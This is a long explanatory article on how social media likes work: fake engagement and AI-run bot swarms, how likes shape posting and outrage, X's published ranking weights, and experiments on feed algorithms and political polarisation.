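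In the same period, Boris Johnson's Facebook posts attracted suspiciously similar messages of support, such as "I support Boris 100%". The supposed "Boris bots" were real Britons who thought it would be funny to pretend to be fake. Zhang received about six urgent requests to investigate them and gave up after the first two.

Detection therefore has two error rates, and StratCom's tests measure only how many known fakes a platform misses. In 2025 this ranged from 4% of accounts on VKontakte to 96% on TikTok. The tests can't measure how many real people the same system wrongly removes, so a platform could get a perfect score even if it removed many real users.

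The second error matters because real accounts usually far outnumber fake ones. Suppose a platform has a billion accounts, of which 5% are fake, and its detector catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 1% of real users. It would flag 45 million fake accounts and 9.5 million real ones, so about one flagged account in six would belong to a real person.

Zhang suggested that regulators test platforms by posting banned material under controlled conditions to see how much they catch, and by reporting harmless material to see how much they wrongly remove. A similar test of fake-account detection would need a set of accounts known to belong to real people.

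Autolikers fit neither category, because the account belongs to a real person who may have chosen some of its likes while a program added the rest. Zhang said Facebook was unwilling to disable such accounts. Deleting only the automated likes would be fairer to the user, but the platform would have to judge each like separately.

### What language models change

Traditional bots can produce large volumes of activity but converse poorly, and language models make conversation cheap to automate too. In StratCom's 2025 test, an automated system used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, to write posts, and other AI tools to make pictures and videos. After the researchers set it up, it published without human help on every platform they tested. Ten euros was enough to generate hundreds of videos or thousands of images.

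The researchers also bought equal amounts of fake engagement for AI-generated and handmade posts. It arrived faster for the AI posts on X and Instagram, but faster for the handmade ones on Facebook, YouTube and VKontakte. They suggest that the last three platforms are better at recognising automated AI content, but delivery speed is an indirect measure and could also depend on how busy the sellers were.

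Cyabra, a company that sells bot detection, compared older bots with recent ones for the same publication. The older accounts mostly liked and shared each other's posts in closed groups, which raised their like and share counts but often failed to reach real people. The newer ones leave short, relevant comments under posts by journalists, influencers and politicians, where people are already reading. They also rely less on hashtags and interact less with each other, which leaves fewer of the links that detection systems search for.

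Such a campaign fakes the appearance of many separate people, not just a number. A reader who sees 1,000 likes on the onion-tea post learns only that 1,000 accounts pressed a button, but if those accounts each describe a father, an aunt or a neighbour whose arteries the tea cleared, they seem to have independent evidence. A large group of such accounts run by one operator, each with its own voice, is called an AI swarm, and the agreement it creates is called a synthetic consensus.

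Comments may well be more persuasive than likes, but in the earlier experiment with misleading headlines, participants rated them only slightly more reliable when the comments expressed belief than when they expressed doubt. Participants saw only a few comments, so the result doesn't show how they would react to hundreds spread over several weeks.

Cyabra's main example is the online discussion of a Russian drone incursion into Poland in September 2025. Cyabra examined 3,622 profiles and classified 22% of them, about 800, as inauthentic. Many of these accounts deflected blame from Russia or attacked Polish leaders, using AI-generated images and believable local names. Unlike the accounts behind StratCom's purchased likes, they had no known owner, so there is no simple way to check how many were really fake. If detectors now look for human-like accounts that join ordinary conversations, the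 risk of accusing real people probably rises.

Each AI-run account must still pass the platform's registration checks. The University of Cambridge mentions a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to run automated conversations. At $0.10 per code, verifying that many would cost only $114, so price alone would deter few people. But phone numbers can still be traced, and Jon Roozenbeek, one of the leaders of the Cambridge project, sees the dependence on them as a "choke point" in the trade.

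In *Mass Manipulation in Simulated Social Networks*, Kainz, Sulik and colleagues (2026) simulated how a persistent liar can influence a whole network. Their 50 simple computer agents talked about one another's honesty. One agent never told the truth but tried to persuade the rest that it was highly honest. Each lie had a 10% chance of producing a visible giveaway, like a blush, so the others had some evidence against the liar.

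In one version, the agents preferred to talk about those they already knew well. One agent's familiarity with another was the number of messages it had received from that agent plus the number it had received about that agent. Under the standard settings, an agent twice as familiar as another was about nine times as likely to become the topic. Familiarity works rather like an engagement count here, since every message raises it, whether true or false. The liar did well in these conditions, and opinions became unstable and polarised.

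When the agents chose topics at random, the liar's influence collapsed in every type of network that Kainz and colleagues tried, and opinions broadly matched reality. The researchers suggest that people could protect themselves by reading about a wider range of topics, but they left testing whether real people could follow this advice to later work. The simulation also had no like counts or language models, and only one liar rather than a swarm.

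The simulated agents can't show how AI agents built on language models would respond to a visible count. An assistant that chooses posts or products for its user might treat popularity as evidence, because people often do so in the text language models learn from. But its developer could instruct it to ignore the counts. Researchers could test this by showing agents the same posts with randomly varied counts, as they have done with people. If the agents preferred posts with higher counts, fake likes could influence users who never saw the counts themselves.

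## How likes shape what people post, and how hostile it becomes

The woman who wrote the onion-tea post will probably remember its 12,000 likes when she decides what to write next. If someone else secretly bought those likes, they will influence her in the same way. Her later posts then affect everyone who reads them, including people who never look at like counts.

Critics of social media argue that contempt for political opponents earns extra likes, so users learn to express more of it and the opposing camps end up hating each other more. There is fairly good evidence that contempt earns extra likes, but much weaker evidence that this increases hatred between the camps.

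### A simple rule for learning from likes

Psychologists describe this kind of learning with a short formula. A person expects a certain number of likes for each type of post, and every new result moves that expectation part of the way towards the number the post received:

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (likes received − old expectation)

The part in brackets is the prediction error, or how surprising the result was. The learning rate lies between 0, where the person learns nothing, and 1, where she relies only on the result of her last post.

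Suppose the owner of the onion-tea account expects 300 likes for anything she posts and has a learning rate of 0.2. Each week she writes a calm post about a remedy and an angry one that accuses a rival party's supporters of laughing at sick people.

| Week | Likes for the calm post | New expectation for calm posts | Likes for the angry post | New expectation for angry posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
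| 1 | 300 | 300 | 900 | 420 |
| 2 | 250 | 290 | 800 | 496 |
| 3 | 310 | 294 | 700 | 537 |

Her first angry post got 600 more likes than she expected, so her expectation for angry posts rose by a fifth of that, or 120. After three weeks, she expected nearly twice as many likes for an angry post as for a calm one. If she then chose between the two in proportion to expected likes, about 65% of her posts would be angry. She might never notice the change, and she might not feel any angrier.

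The surprises shrink from 600 to 380 to 204, even though the angry posts still do far better than the calm ones. If the fourth got 400 likes, she would be disappointed, although that number would have delighted her a month earlier. The rule therefore predicts fast learning that soon levels off. It applies equally to calm posts, so if her followers had given the calm post 900 likes, she would have learned to stay calm.

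### Likes and how often people post

Likes could affect both how often people post and what they say, and researchers know more about the effect on how often they post. In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) adapted a model of how animals press levers for rewards. In the model, posting takes effort, but waiting means missing out on likes. People whose recent posts have earned many likes miss out on more by waiting, so they should post again sooner.

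They tested this on more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. Instagram users waited about 18% (roughly eight hours) less between posts when their recent rate of likes was high than when it was low. On the forums, the difference ranged from 8% to 18%. For about 70% of the Instagram users, the learning model fitted better than one in which people post at a steady pace and ignore likes.

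A good holiday could produce both more photographs and more likes, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They asked 176 people to post memes whenever they wanted for 25 minutes and showed them likes that supposedly came from other participants. People took about 11% longer between posts when each post got 0 to 9 likes than when it got 10 to 19.

Habit also affects when people post. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models of how 2,696 Twitter users timed their posts. The best models combined learning from likes with a tendency to keep posting at one's recent pace regardless of likes, and they also fitted better than Lindström's model. The most frequent posters were the most habitual, and there was some evidence that they reacted less when a post got fewer likes than expected. The people who produce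 most of the posts in a feed may therefore be among the least responsive to their latest likes. Ceylan, Anderson and Wood (2023) similarly argued that much of the sharing of misinformation comes from habit.

Field experiments give better evidence of cause and effect, but they need a control group. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026), researchers gave awards to Reddit users who were in the middle of a burst of activity. Users post in bursts, so activity usually fell afterwards, even in the control group. Without that group, the awards might have seemed to discourage posting.

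*How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) reports an experiment with 4.9 million Twitter users in September 2021. Twitter chose a third of these users at random and, for two weeks, multiplied their tweets' ranking scores by 16, so other people saw the tweets more often. The boosted users received an average of 724 likes, retweets and replies, compared with 269 for the others. Over the next two weeks, the boosted users wrote about 1.7% more tweets than the others and spent about 1% more time on Twitter.

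The averages misleadingly suggest a tiny response to a huge increase. The median user received eight engagements in both groups, so the boost gave most people little or nothing to respond to. The authors also estimate that most users would barely react to one more engagement, while a small minority would react strongly. The boost may also have brought some users new followers, which could explain part of the effect.

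The first few likes seem to matter most. *Paying Attention* (Srinivasan, 2023) analysed two billion Reddit posts and found that people posted much more after a post got its first 20 upvotes, while the next 200 added only a little. Srinivasan also used AI-controlled accounts to comment on strangers' posts. Three comments led people to write 15% more posts over the following week. Six comments had no effect on average, partly because other users disliked these comments more and accused the commenters of being bots more often. The paper cites an earlier Facebook experiment by Eckles and colleagues in which 10% more feedback led to 0.7% more new posts.

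Attention makes people post more, usually by a modest amount. But the experiments by Mummalaneni and colleagues and by Srinivasan measured how much people posted, and people can post more without becoming more hostile.

### Whether likes teach outrage

The main evidence on what people learn to say comes from Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*. They define moral outrage as feelings such as anger, disgust and contempt, together with blame or a wish to punish, in response to something that violates a person's morals. They trained software to recognise it using 26,000 hand-labelled tweets.

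The researchers then analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. About half of these users had tweeted about the 2018 hearings to confirm Brett Kavanaugh to the US Supreme Court, and most of them were politically engaged. The rest had tweeted about a passenger whom United Airlines had forcibly removed from an overbooked flight.

When likes and shares on a user's outraged tweets doubled, the user expressed about 2% to 3% more outrage the next day they tweeted. The analysis accounted for how often people tweeted, how many followers they had, how outraged they had been in the past week and how much feedback their other tweets received. For someone who writes four outraged tweets a day, a 2.5% increase means one extra outraged tweet every ten days.

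If feedback stayed at twice its old level, the model implies that outrage would stay a few per cent higher rather than keep growing every day. If each further doubling had the same effect, eight times the usual feedback would increase outrage by about 6% to 9%. Brady and colleagues point out that small effects can still add up across a whole network. That is true of the total amount of outrage, but it doesn't mean that likes have transformed many individual users.

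Consistent with the update rule, people in both groups expressed more outrage after their earlier outrage had earned more feedback than usual. The effect was weaker among people who had been tweeting for longer, which also fits the rule if learning levels off. Less feedback than usual reduced outrage only in the Kavanaugh group, perhaps because missing likes are harder to notice than new ones.

News could explain part of the pattern, since people have reason to like outraged posts on the first day of a scandal and to express more outrage themselves if it continues the next day. The result held when the researchers accounted for events on particular days, but they acknowledge that this kind of data can't establish cause.

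They therefore ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from an imaginary social network, then chose 30 times whether to "post" an outraged political tweet or a neutral one. The researchers rewarded them for collecting as many likes as possible. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes, and participants gradually chose them more often.

In the second experiment, some participants got more likes for outraged tweets and others got more for neutral ones. Both groups learned to post what their network liked. The group rewarded for neutral tweets learned at least as readily as the other, so likes can also encourage restraint when an audience favours it.

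The experiments show that people can learn to express outrage from likes, but the researchers told participants to pursue likes and had them choose between two posts they hadn't written themselves. Someone posting under her real name, where her employer can see it, may care about things other than likes.

Participants also learned from what they read. When three-quarters of the tweets in the imaginary network were outraged, people chose outrage over neutrality by about five to one on their first turn, before they had received any likes. They then learned less from likes. Similarly, Twitter users in more ideologically extreme networks expressed more outrage than their own politics predicted and responded less to feedback. If the onion-tea author follows enough angry accounts, she may pick up their tone even if it earns her no extra likes.

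### What hostile posts earn

People can learn hostility from likes only if hostile posts receive more of them. According to the review *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden found that animosity towards the other political side strongly predicted engagement across platforms. This shows that users have an incentive to attack opponents, but not that they respond to it. Engagement can also include angry comments, which the person posting may not enjoy.

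Likes may encourage politicians to be uncivil. *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate* (Markowitz and Taylor, 2025) describes a study by Frimer and colleagues of more than 1.2 million tweets by members of the US government. Uncivil tweets got more likes than civil ones, and Frimer and colleagues concluded that politicians learned from this and "doubled down". But a bitter political fight could also make politicians ruder and their followers more inclined to like rude tweets, so likes may not fully explain the incivility.

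News organisations pay attention to engagement too. Mukerjee, Yang and Peng (2023), in *Metrics in action*, studied 2.2 million Facebook posts from 29 US outlets between 2015 and 2019. Engagement with a topic affected how the outlets covered it later, but the effect was much stronger for some outlets and topics than for others. A newsroom may cover immigration more often because the topic is popular without covering it more angrily.

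The evidence on hate speech is less consistent. According to the social approval theory of online hate, people post hate speech mainly to win praise from like-minded users, and less to hurt the people it targets. Markowitz and Taylor tested the theory on 110 million messages from Parler, a lightly moderated platform popular with American conservatives, and summarised earlier tests on other platforms.

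| Where people posted | What followed approval of hateful messages |
|---|---|
| Posts on Parler | Less hate in the next post, but more in the following week |
| Comments on Parler | Less hate in the next comment, but more toxic language over the next week and month |
| Gab | No clear link between likes and toxicity in the next post or over three months |
| X | More hate after likes and supportive replies |

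Markowitz and Taylor suggest that people often write their next message before they have seen all the approval for the last one. This would explain why likes had no immediate effect, but not why hate became less likely. People may vary what they write, so an unusually hateful post, which attracts the most upvotes, tends to be followed by a milder one. The longer-term increase could also have another cause, such as an author gradually moving into a more extreme circle that shares and applauds her views.

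Some people stay hostile without any extra reward. *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024) followed Reddit users after a mass ban. Those who became more toxic received no extra approval from other users, so the theory predicts they would calm down, but overall toxicity stayed level for seven months. The paper suggests that some users harass people for amusement, and a troll may count an angry reply as a success.

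Researchers could get better evidence by randomly assigning real accounts to receive extra likes on either their hostile posts or their calm ones. This would reward hostility, though, which is a good reason to be cautious about trying it.

### Posting what will be popular

People can sometimes tell what their followers want without trial and error. In *Strategic Expression, Popularity Traps, and Welfare in Social Media* (2024, revised March 2026), Kanik and Hakobyan work out what happens when everyone anticipates likes and posts accordingly.

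In the model, each person has a fixed opinion and knows how many of their followers hold each view. Followers like a post only if it matches their opinion. People enjoy getting likes and seeing popular posts they agree with. They dislike seeing popular posts they disagree with, and they dislike posting things they don't believe.

Suppose 100 people include 45 in each of two opposing camps and 10 who are neutral. Nora is neutral, and her 20 followers are split in the same proportions, with 9 in each camp and 2 neutral. With the weights from one of the paper's examples, each like on her own post earns her 2 points, plus 1 if she believes what she posted or minus 1 if she posted a camp's view instead.

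An honest post gets Nora 2 likes worth 3 points each, or 6 points. A partisan post gets her 9 likes worth 1 point each, or 9 points. So she posts the partisan view, and so do the other nine neutral people. If the ten split evenly between the two camps, the platform shows 50 posts from each camp and none from the middle, although nobody has changed their mind.

With these weights, this happens whenever fewer than about 14 of the 100 people are neutral. When more than 60 are neutral, the same incentive makes the platform look more united. If 70 people are neutral and each camp has 15, a camp member has 14 neutral followers and only 3 who share her view. An honest post earns her 9 points and a neutral one 14, so she hides her opinion. The model therefore predicts that popularity will exaggerate division during a bitter election and unity during a national celebration.

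Nora can still end up worse off, because she also reads other people's posts. Switching gained her 3 points. Suppose she follows 20 people in the same proportions as her followers. If the two neutral people among them had posted honestly, their 4 likes would have given her 4 points. But they switch too, so she sees two more partisan posts with 9 likes each, which lose her 18 points. She ends up 19 points worse off than if everyone had been honest. Kanik and Hakobyan call this a popularity trap. Nora can't escape it alone, because going back to an honest post would lose her the 3 points without changing what the others post.

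Feeds that match users with like-minded posts can reduce polarisation in this model, although many people blame them for it. If the platform showed Nora's posts to 4 neutral people and 8 from each camp, an honest post would earn 12 points and a partisan post 8. She would then say what she thinks, and neutral posts would reappear. In a mostly neutral society, matching would likewise encourage camp members to speak up again. The platform would then look more divided than without matching, but no more divided than its users are.

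These conclusions depend heavily on the assumption that opinions never change. The model can't show whether Nora would come to believe her partisan posts after writing them for a year, or whether like-minded followers would make anyone more extreme. Real people also like posts for reasons other than agreement, such as friendship or a good joke. The model measures polarisation by how few neutral posts appear, which is closer to ideological than affective polarisation, because a post can be partisan without being hostile.

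### Other sources of hostility

More outrage online doesn't always mean more dislike between political camps. An airline that drags a passenger off a plane could outrage many people on both sides. Outrage can also help people organise against a real injustice. Brady and colleagues measured expressions of outrage in tweets, not how the tweets' writers or readers felt about the other party.

Moral language tends to attract hostile replies. *Moralized language predicts hate speech on social media* found that each additional moral word in a post by a politician, journalist or activist was associated with 11% to 16% higher odds of hate speech in a reply. Like counts may encourage people to write such posts, but a post's subject could also explain some of the link between moral words and hate speech. A post about abortion will probably contain more moral words than one about road repairs, and attract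 more abuse regardless of its wording.

Events outside the platform seem to explain much of the change in political hostility over time. *The event-driven nature of online political hostility* (Rasmussen and Petersen, 2023) attributes every major shift in hostility on Twitter in the United States during the 2020 election year to an offline event. Users in the most hostile and like-minded networks magnified the reaction, and likes might help explain who did so.

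*Social media users experience more political hostility*, a survey across several countries, found that the same status-driven people were hostile online and face to face. Users in less equal and less democratic countries also experienced more hostility. The survey relied on people's own reports and can't establish causes, but it is a reason to doubt that like counts create most hostile users. People who badly want status may find likes especially rewarding, but they may have been just as hostile in person before platforms had like buttons.

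### What onlookers conclude about the other camp

Even people who don't reply to a furious political post may form an opinion of those who share its writer's politics, and they often overestimate how angry the writer is. *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (Brady, Luo and colleagues, 2023) compared how outraged Twitter users said they were, when surveyed close to the time they posted, with how outraged they seemed to people who read their messages. The readers saw more outrage than the users reported, and the gap was larger among readers who spent more time on social media to learn about politics.

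Authors might exaggerate their anger to impress an audience, as the popularity model would predict, and then admit in private that they were fairly calm. Brady told Nordot that early data suggested such exaggeration couldn't be the whole explanation, but that his study wasn't designed to separate authors' motives from observers' bias. In *Amplification of emotion on social media*, Goldenberg and Willer likewise describe this bias as adding to whatever authors and sharers do to amplify emotion.

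Brady and colleagues then ran experiments on how such mistakes about individuals affect beliefs about groups. People who overestimated the outrage in individual messages also overestimated the outrage of the whole network. They thought hostile communication was more normal there, and the group was more extreme and disliked its opponents more.

High like counts could make these mistakes worse, although the experiments studied the messages themselves rather than their like counts. Suppose 100 supporters of a rival party each write one post, and the five furious posts get five times as many likes as each of the others. The furious posts then make up 5% of the total but receive about 21% of the likes. A reader who treats likes as votes will think anger is about four times as common in that party as it is. She will overestimate it even more if the ranking system shows her mostly popular posts.

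How this mistaken belief affects the reader is less clear. Carriere, in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, summarises the 2023 experiments as showing an increase in affective polarisation, but the original paper describes an increase in how polarised people believed a group to be. Someone who thinks the other party despises her may well come to despise it in return. She may also decide that political arguments online aren't worth reading, or find that a neighbour who votes for that party is still friendly to her. An experiment could test this by showing people high or low like counts on hostile posts and measuring, some weeks later, how they felt about the other party's voters.

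## Likes as an input to the feed algorithm, and the evidence on polarisation

On most large platforms, a ranking algorithm heavily influences whether people see the furious posts that can distort their view of the other camp. There is good evidence that X's algorithm shows people more hostile posts than a chronological feed would. It is much less clear that this makes people dislike the other camp for more than a few days, or that the algorithm's use of likes is responsible.

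### Ranking two posts by hand

When a user opens her feed, the platform collects posts it could show her. For each one, it estimates how likely she is to like it, reply to it, repost it and so on. It multiplies each probability by a weight, which is the value the platform places on that action, and adds up the results:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Here S is the post's score, each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is that action's weight. Posts with higher scores generally appear higher in the feed.

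Twitter (now X) published much of its ranking code in March 2023. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes how the algorithm started with about 1,500 posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user followed, and narrowed them down. A like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5, so one expected reply counted as much as 27 expected likes.

Suppose the system has two posts to show a user called Elena, the onion-tea post and an angry post that mocks supporters of a rival party. Elena often likes posts about home remedies but rarely comments on them, whereas she sometimes gets drawn into political arguments.

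| | Onion-tea post | Angry post |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Elena likes it | 20% | 4% |
| Chance that she reposts it | 5% | 2% |
| Chance that she replies | 1% | 3% |
| Score with the 2023 weights | 0.285 | 0.445 |
| Score if a reply has a weight of 5 | 0.200 | 0.190 |

With the 2023 weights, the onion-tea post scores (0.5 × 0.20) + (1 × 0.05) + (13.5 × 0.01) = 0.285. The angry post scores (0.5 × 0.04) + (1 × 0.02) + (13.5 × 0.03) = 0.445, so it ranks higher even though Elena is only a fifth as likely to like it.

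In August 2026, X published new weights that cut the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5. Changing that one number in the example puts the onion-tea post narrowly ahead. Likes now make up half of its score, and without likes the angry post would lead again, by 0.17 to 0.10. A like has a small weight, but people like posts much more often than they reply, so likes can still decide the order.

The real formula is much longer. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post about the August code, counts about sixty predictions in it, including whether the user will mute, block or report the author. According to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026), copying a link to a post counted 40 times as much as liking it. In early December, Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* gave a like a weight of 0.708 and a click on "not interested" a weight of −55.72. With those weights, a one-in-400 chance that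 Elena is not interested would cancel almost a one-in-five chance that she likes the post.

Mick, an X user who reads each release of the code, reported that the "not interested" penalty had risen four times since August. Any worked example therefore goes out of date quickly. In 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* also noted frequent changes. It supported the heavy weight on negative feedback because users can improve their feeds by marking what they don't want.

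Facebook's 2018 change to promote "meaningful social interactions" also gave comments more weight than likes. But a new formula doesn't always change people's feeds as much as its description suggests. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) examined three of Facebook's ranking updates, including one in 2021 that was meant to make political and civic news less visible. Political posts' share of the feed shifted, but the estimated change in the number of political posts people saw was less than 1%.

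### Why ranking doesn't need a visible count

X's system uses likes before it applies the weights. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* explains that X's model learned what to recommend partly from which posts had drawn many likes, replies and reposts. The 2023 model also used past engagement between users, authors and posts to make its predictions. According to X's description of its 2026 code, the system looks up engagement counts for the posts it is considering.

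Some rules depend on the raw number of likes. By Mick's reading, strangers can find a post in one more way after its first like, and in another after its 32nd. X also tests some new posts from accounts with fewer than 50,000 followers by showing them to strangers, and early likes help determine which posts it chooses. The onion-tea account has too many followers for that trial, but a smaller rival could benefit from a few bought likes in the first hour if X failed to recognise them as fake.

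None of this requires visible like counts. If X hid every count, Elena's two scores could stay the same. Chuai and colleagues point out that greater privacy could even help controversial posts. If people became slightly more willing to like such posts because other readers couldn't see their names, the algorithm might show the posts to more people.

A visible count can still affect ranking indirectly. In the experiments described earlier, people were more likely to like an advert when it already showed a like. Each extra like is also an input to the algorithm, so hiding the count could weaken this feedback loop without changing any of the algorithm's weights.

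Anyone can check the arithmetic in published code, but they can't tell from it what the model will predict about a particular post. According to Leibniz-HBI, preferences for Musk's posts were openly visible in earlier versions of the code, whereas any political bias in the new version would be inside the trained model. Researchers therefore have to examine real feeds to find out what the algorithm favours.

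The formula may help false claims because it is a sum, so a post that people are unlikely to reply to can make up the difference with likes. Li and Gao compared tweets about the 2024 US election that had the same total engagement. Replies made up 33% of the engagement with tweets that linked to unreliable sites, compared with 46% for tweets that linked to reliable ones.

Researchers who rebuilt the 2023 algorithm and simulated it argue that adding likes and replies together gives unreliable posts an advantage, because a like takes one click and no reading, while a reply takes thought. In their simulations, changing the weights did little to reduce that advantage and sometimes increased it.

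This account of how likes could help the onion-tea post is reasonable, but it overstates the value of replies. People can type an insult such as "You people are idiots" in about two seconds. An algorithm that favours replies over likes might hold back misinformation that people like without thinking, but it might also promote political posts that start fights.

### What the algorithm puts in front of people

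Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested what Twitter's ranking favoured. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated both sets, mixed together in random order.

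| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards an opposing political group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other camp | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own camp | +0.08 |
| Reader's wish to see more tweets like it | +0.06 |
| The same wish, for political tweets | −0.18 |

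A random tweet from the ranked feed would seem angrier than one from the chronological feed about 63% of the time. The effect on how readers felt about the other political side was smaller, equivalent to about 55% on the same measure. Readers slightly preferred the ranked feed's tweets overall but liked its political tweets less than the chronological feed's. Twitter's experiments had found that the ranked feed kept people on the site longer, so a feed can hold people's attention with political posts they would rather not see.

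Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the ten tweets that each person most wanted to see. Its tweets were less angry and less partisan than those in Twitter's ranked feed. But hostility fell mainly because the third feed left out attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Readers did not feel clearly better about the other side than they did with the ranked feed. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them already picked by Twitter's algorithm, so a larger pool might have contained more civil posts from the other side.

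*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that the algorithm strongly favours popular posts. In the summer of 2023, the researchers collected the first 100 posts in each type of feed for hundreds of users.

| Content of the feed | Ranked | Chronological |
|---|---|---|
| Average likes per post | 13,212 | 2,781 |
| Median likes per post | 933 | 40 |
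| Political posts | 50% | 47% |
| Posts by political activists | 27% | 22% |
| Posts by news organisations | 11% | 27% |

A few extremely popular posts raise both averages, so the medians better represent a typical post. A post with 40 likes was typical of the chronological feed but would have been well within the bottom quarter of the ranked one. Users of the ranked feed see mostly high counts, which could strengthen any social proof. The ranked feed had only slightly more politics than the chronological one, but activists supplied more of the posts and news organisations far fewer.

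Bonk (2026) reports more recent evidence that X's algorithm favours posts designed to make people angry (*Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*).

Attention is still unequal in a chronological feed, because people choose whom to follow and what to repost. In the model in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), such a feed reduced engagement but spread it more evenly among the accounts that users already reposted. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, simulated a chronological feed and also found that attention was less unequal, but that extreme views were more strongly linked to influence.

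### Whether feelings towards the other camp change

If ranked feeds contain more hostility, replacing them with chronological ones might make people dislike their political opponents less. Guess and colleagues (2023) tested this on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, in cooperation with Meta. People with chronological feeds used the platforms less and saw substantially different political content. Milli and colleagues report that these users' affective polarisation, measured between two weeks and three months after the start, did not change significantly.

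Gauthier and colleagues suspected that turning off a feed algorithm might not undo its earlier effects, because people may keep following accounts they found through the ranked feed. Their experiment on X therefore also tested the effect of turning the algorithm on. They paid active American users to use either the ranked or the chronological feed, chosen at random, for about seven weeks between July and September 2023. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had previously used the chronological feed and 3,759 the ranked one.

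Turning the algorithm on shifted some political opinions to the right. About 25% of those who switched to it thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and gave more priority to issues such as immigration and crime. Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect.

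The accounts people followed help explain the difference. Those who turned the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists, and would keep seeing those activists' posts if they later went back to the chronological feed. But the two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment, so they may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

Turning the algorithm on or off didn't change affective polarisation. The estimated effects on a combined measure of polarisation and party loyalty were within 0.004 standard deviations of zero. The follow lists therefore can't fully explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect on polarisation, since Gauthier and colleagues found none even when they turned the algorithm on.

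The experiment did find signs that the algorithm influenced Republicans and independents but hardly affected Democrats. If so, the algorithm could have increased ideological polarisation by moving the camps further apart on policy, without making them dislike each other more. But the experiment was too small to compare the camps reliably.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) left X's algorithm in place and used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in people's feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as animosity towards the other party, opposition to bipartisanship and support for political violence. A post counted as hostile if it had at least four of them.

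The researchers recruited American Democrats and Republicans in July and August 2024, during the presidential campaign. After three days with normal feeds, the extension changed some participants' feeds for a week. A day after that week ended, participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). In total, 1,256 people completed the study.

| Change to the feed | Hostile posts seen | Feelings towards the other party |
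|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts moved down | 91% fewer | 2.1 points warmer |
| Hostile posts moved up | 23% more | 2.5 points colder |

Each effect is relative to people whose feeds the extension left unchanged. Both effects were only just statistically significant, but they went in opposite directions, as expected. About three-quarters of participants didn't notice any effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

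Piccardi and colleagues say that changes of this size match about three years of rising hostility between American parties. The comparison gives a useful sense of scale but can mislead, because the rise in hostility lasted for years and nobody knows whether these two-point changes lasted a week. People felt less angry and sad while using the calmer feed, but when asked after the experiment about their emotions over the week, they reported no clear difference.

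### Why the experiments seem to disagree

The experiments measured different steps in how a ranking algorithm could polarise users. An algorithm can favour hostile posts, which can change what people see and, in turn, how they feel about the other camp. An effect at one step doesn't guarantee an effect at the next.

| Experiment | What the researchers compared | When they asked about feelings | Effect on feelings towards the other camp |
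|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Ranked and chronological tweets | After each tweet | Slightly worse after ranked tweets |
| Guess and colleagues | Ranked and chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram | Two weeks to three months after the start | No significant change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranked feed turned on or off on X | After about seven weeks | No significant change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | More or fewer hostile posts on X | During the week and the day after | About two points better or worse |

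Timing probably explains part of the disagreement. Someone who has just read that her opponents are laughing at sick people may well think less of them briefly. When a researcher asks about them seven weeks later, she has also spoken to colleagues, watched the news and seen thousands of other posts. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that affective polarisation is too rigid to change much over a short period, but it changed within a week in the 2024 experiment, so rigidity can't be the whole explanation.

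The strength of the change also matters. Moving nearly every hostile post out of sight changes a feed much more than switching it to chronological order, which still shows hostile posts from accounts the user follows. Suppose the switch reduced hostile posts by a fifth. If the effect were proportional to the number removed, the first row of Piccardi's results implies that people would feel about half a point warmer. Piccardi and colleagues designed their experiment to detect changes of two points or more, so a study of that size would probably miss an effect that small.

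The second row leads to a different estimate. Adding 23% more hostile posts had at least as large an effect as removing 91%, so at that rate a one-fifth reduction would have an effect of about two points. The extra posts came from other participants' feeds and may have been more striking than the ones people usually saw, or the difference could be chance. Until somebody measures the effect of several amounts of hostility, it will be hard to say whether the feed experiments were too small or there was little effect to find.

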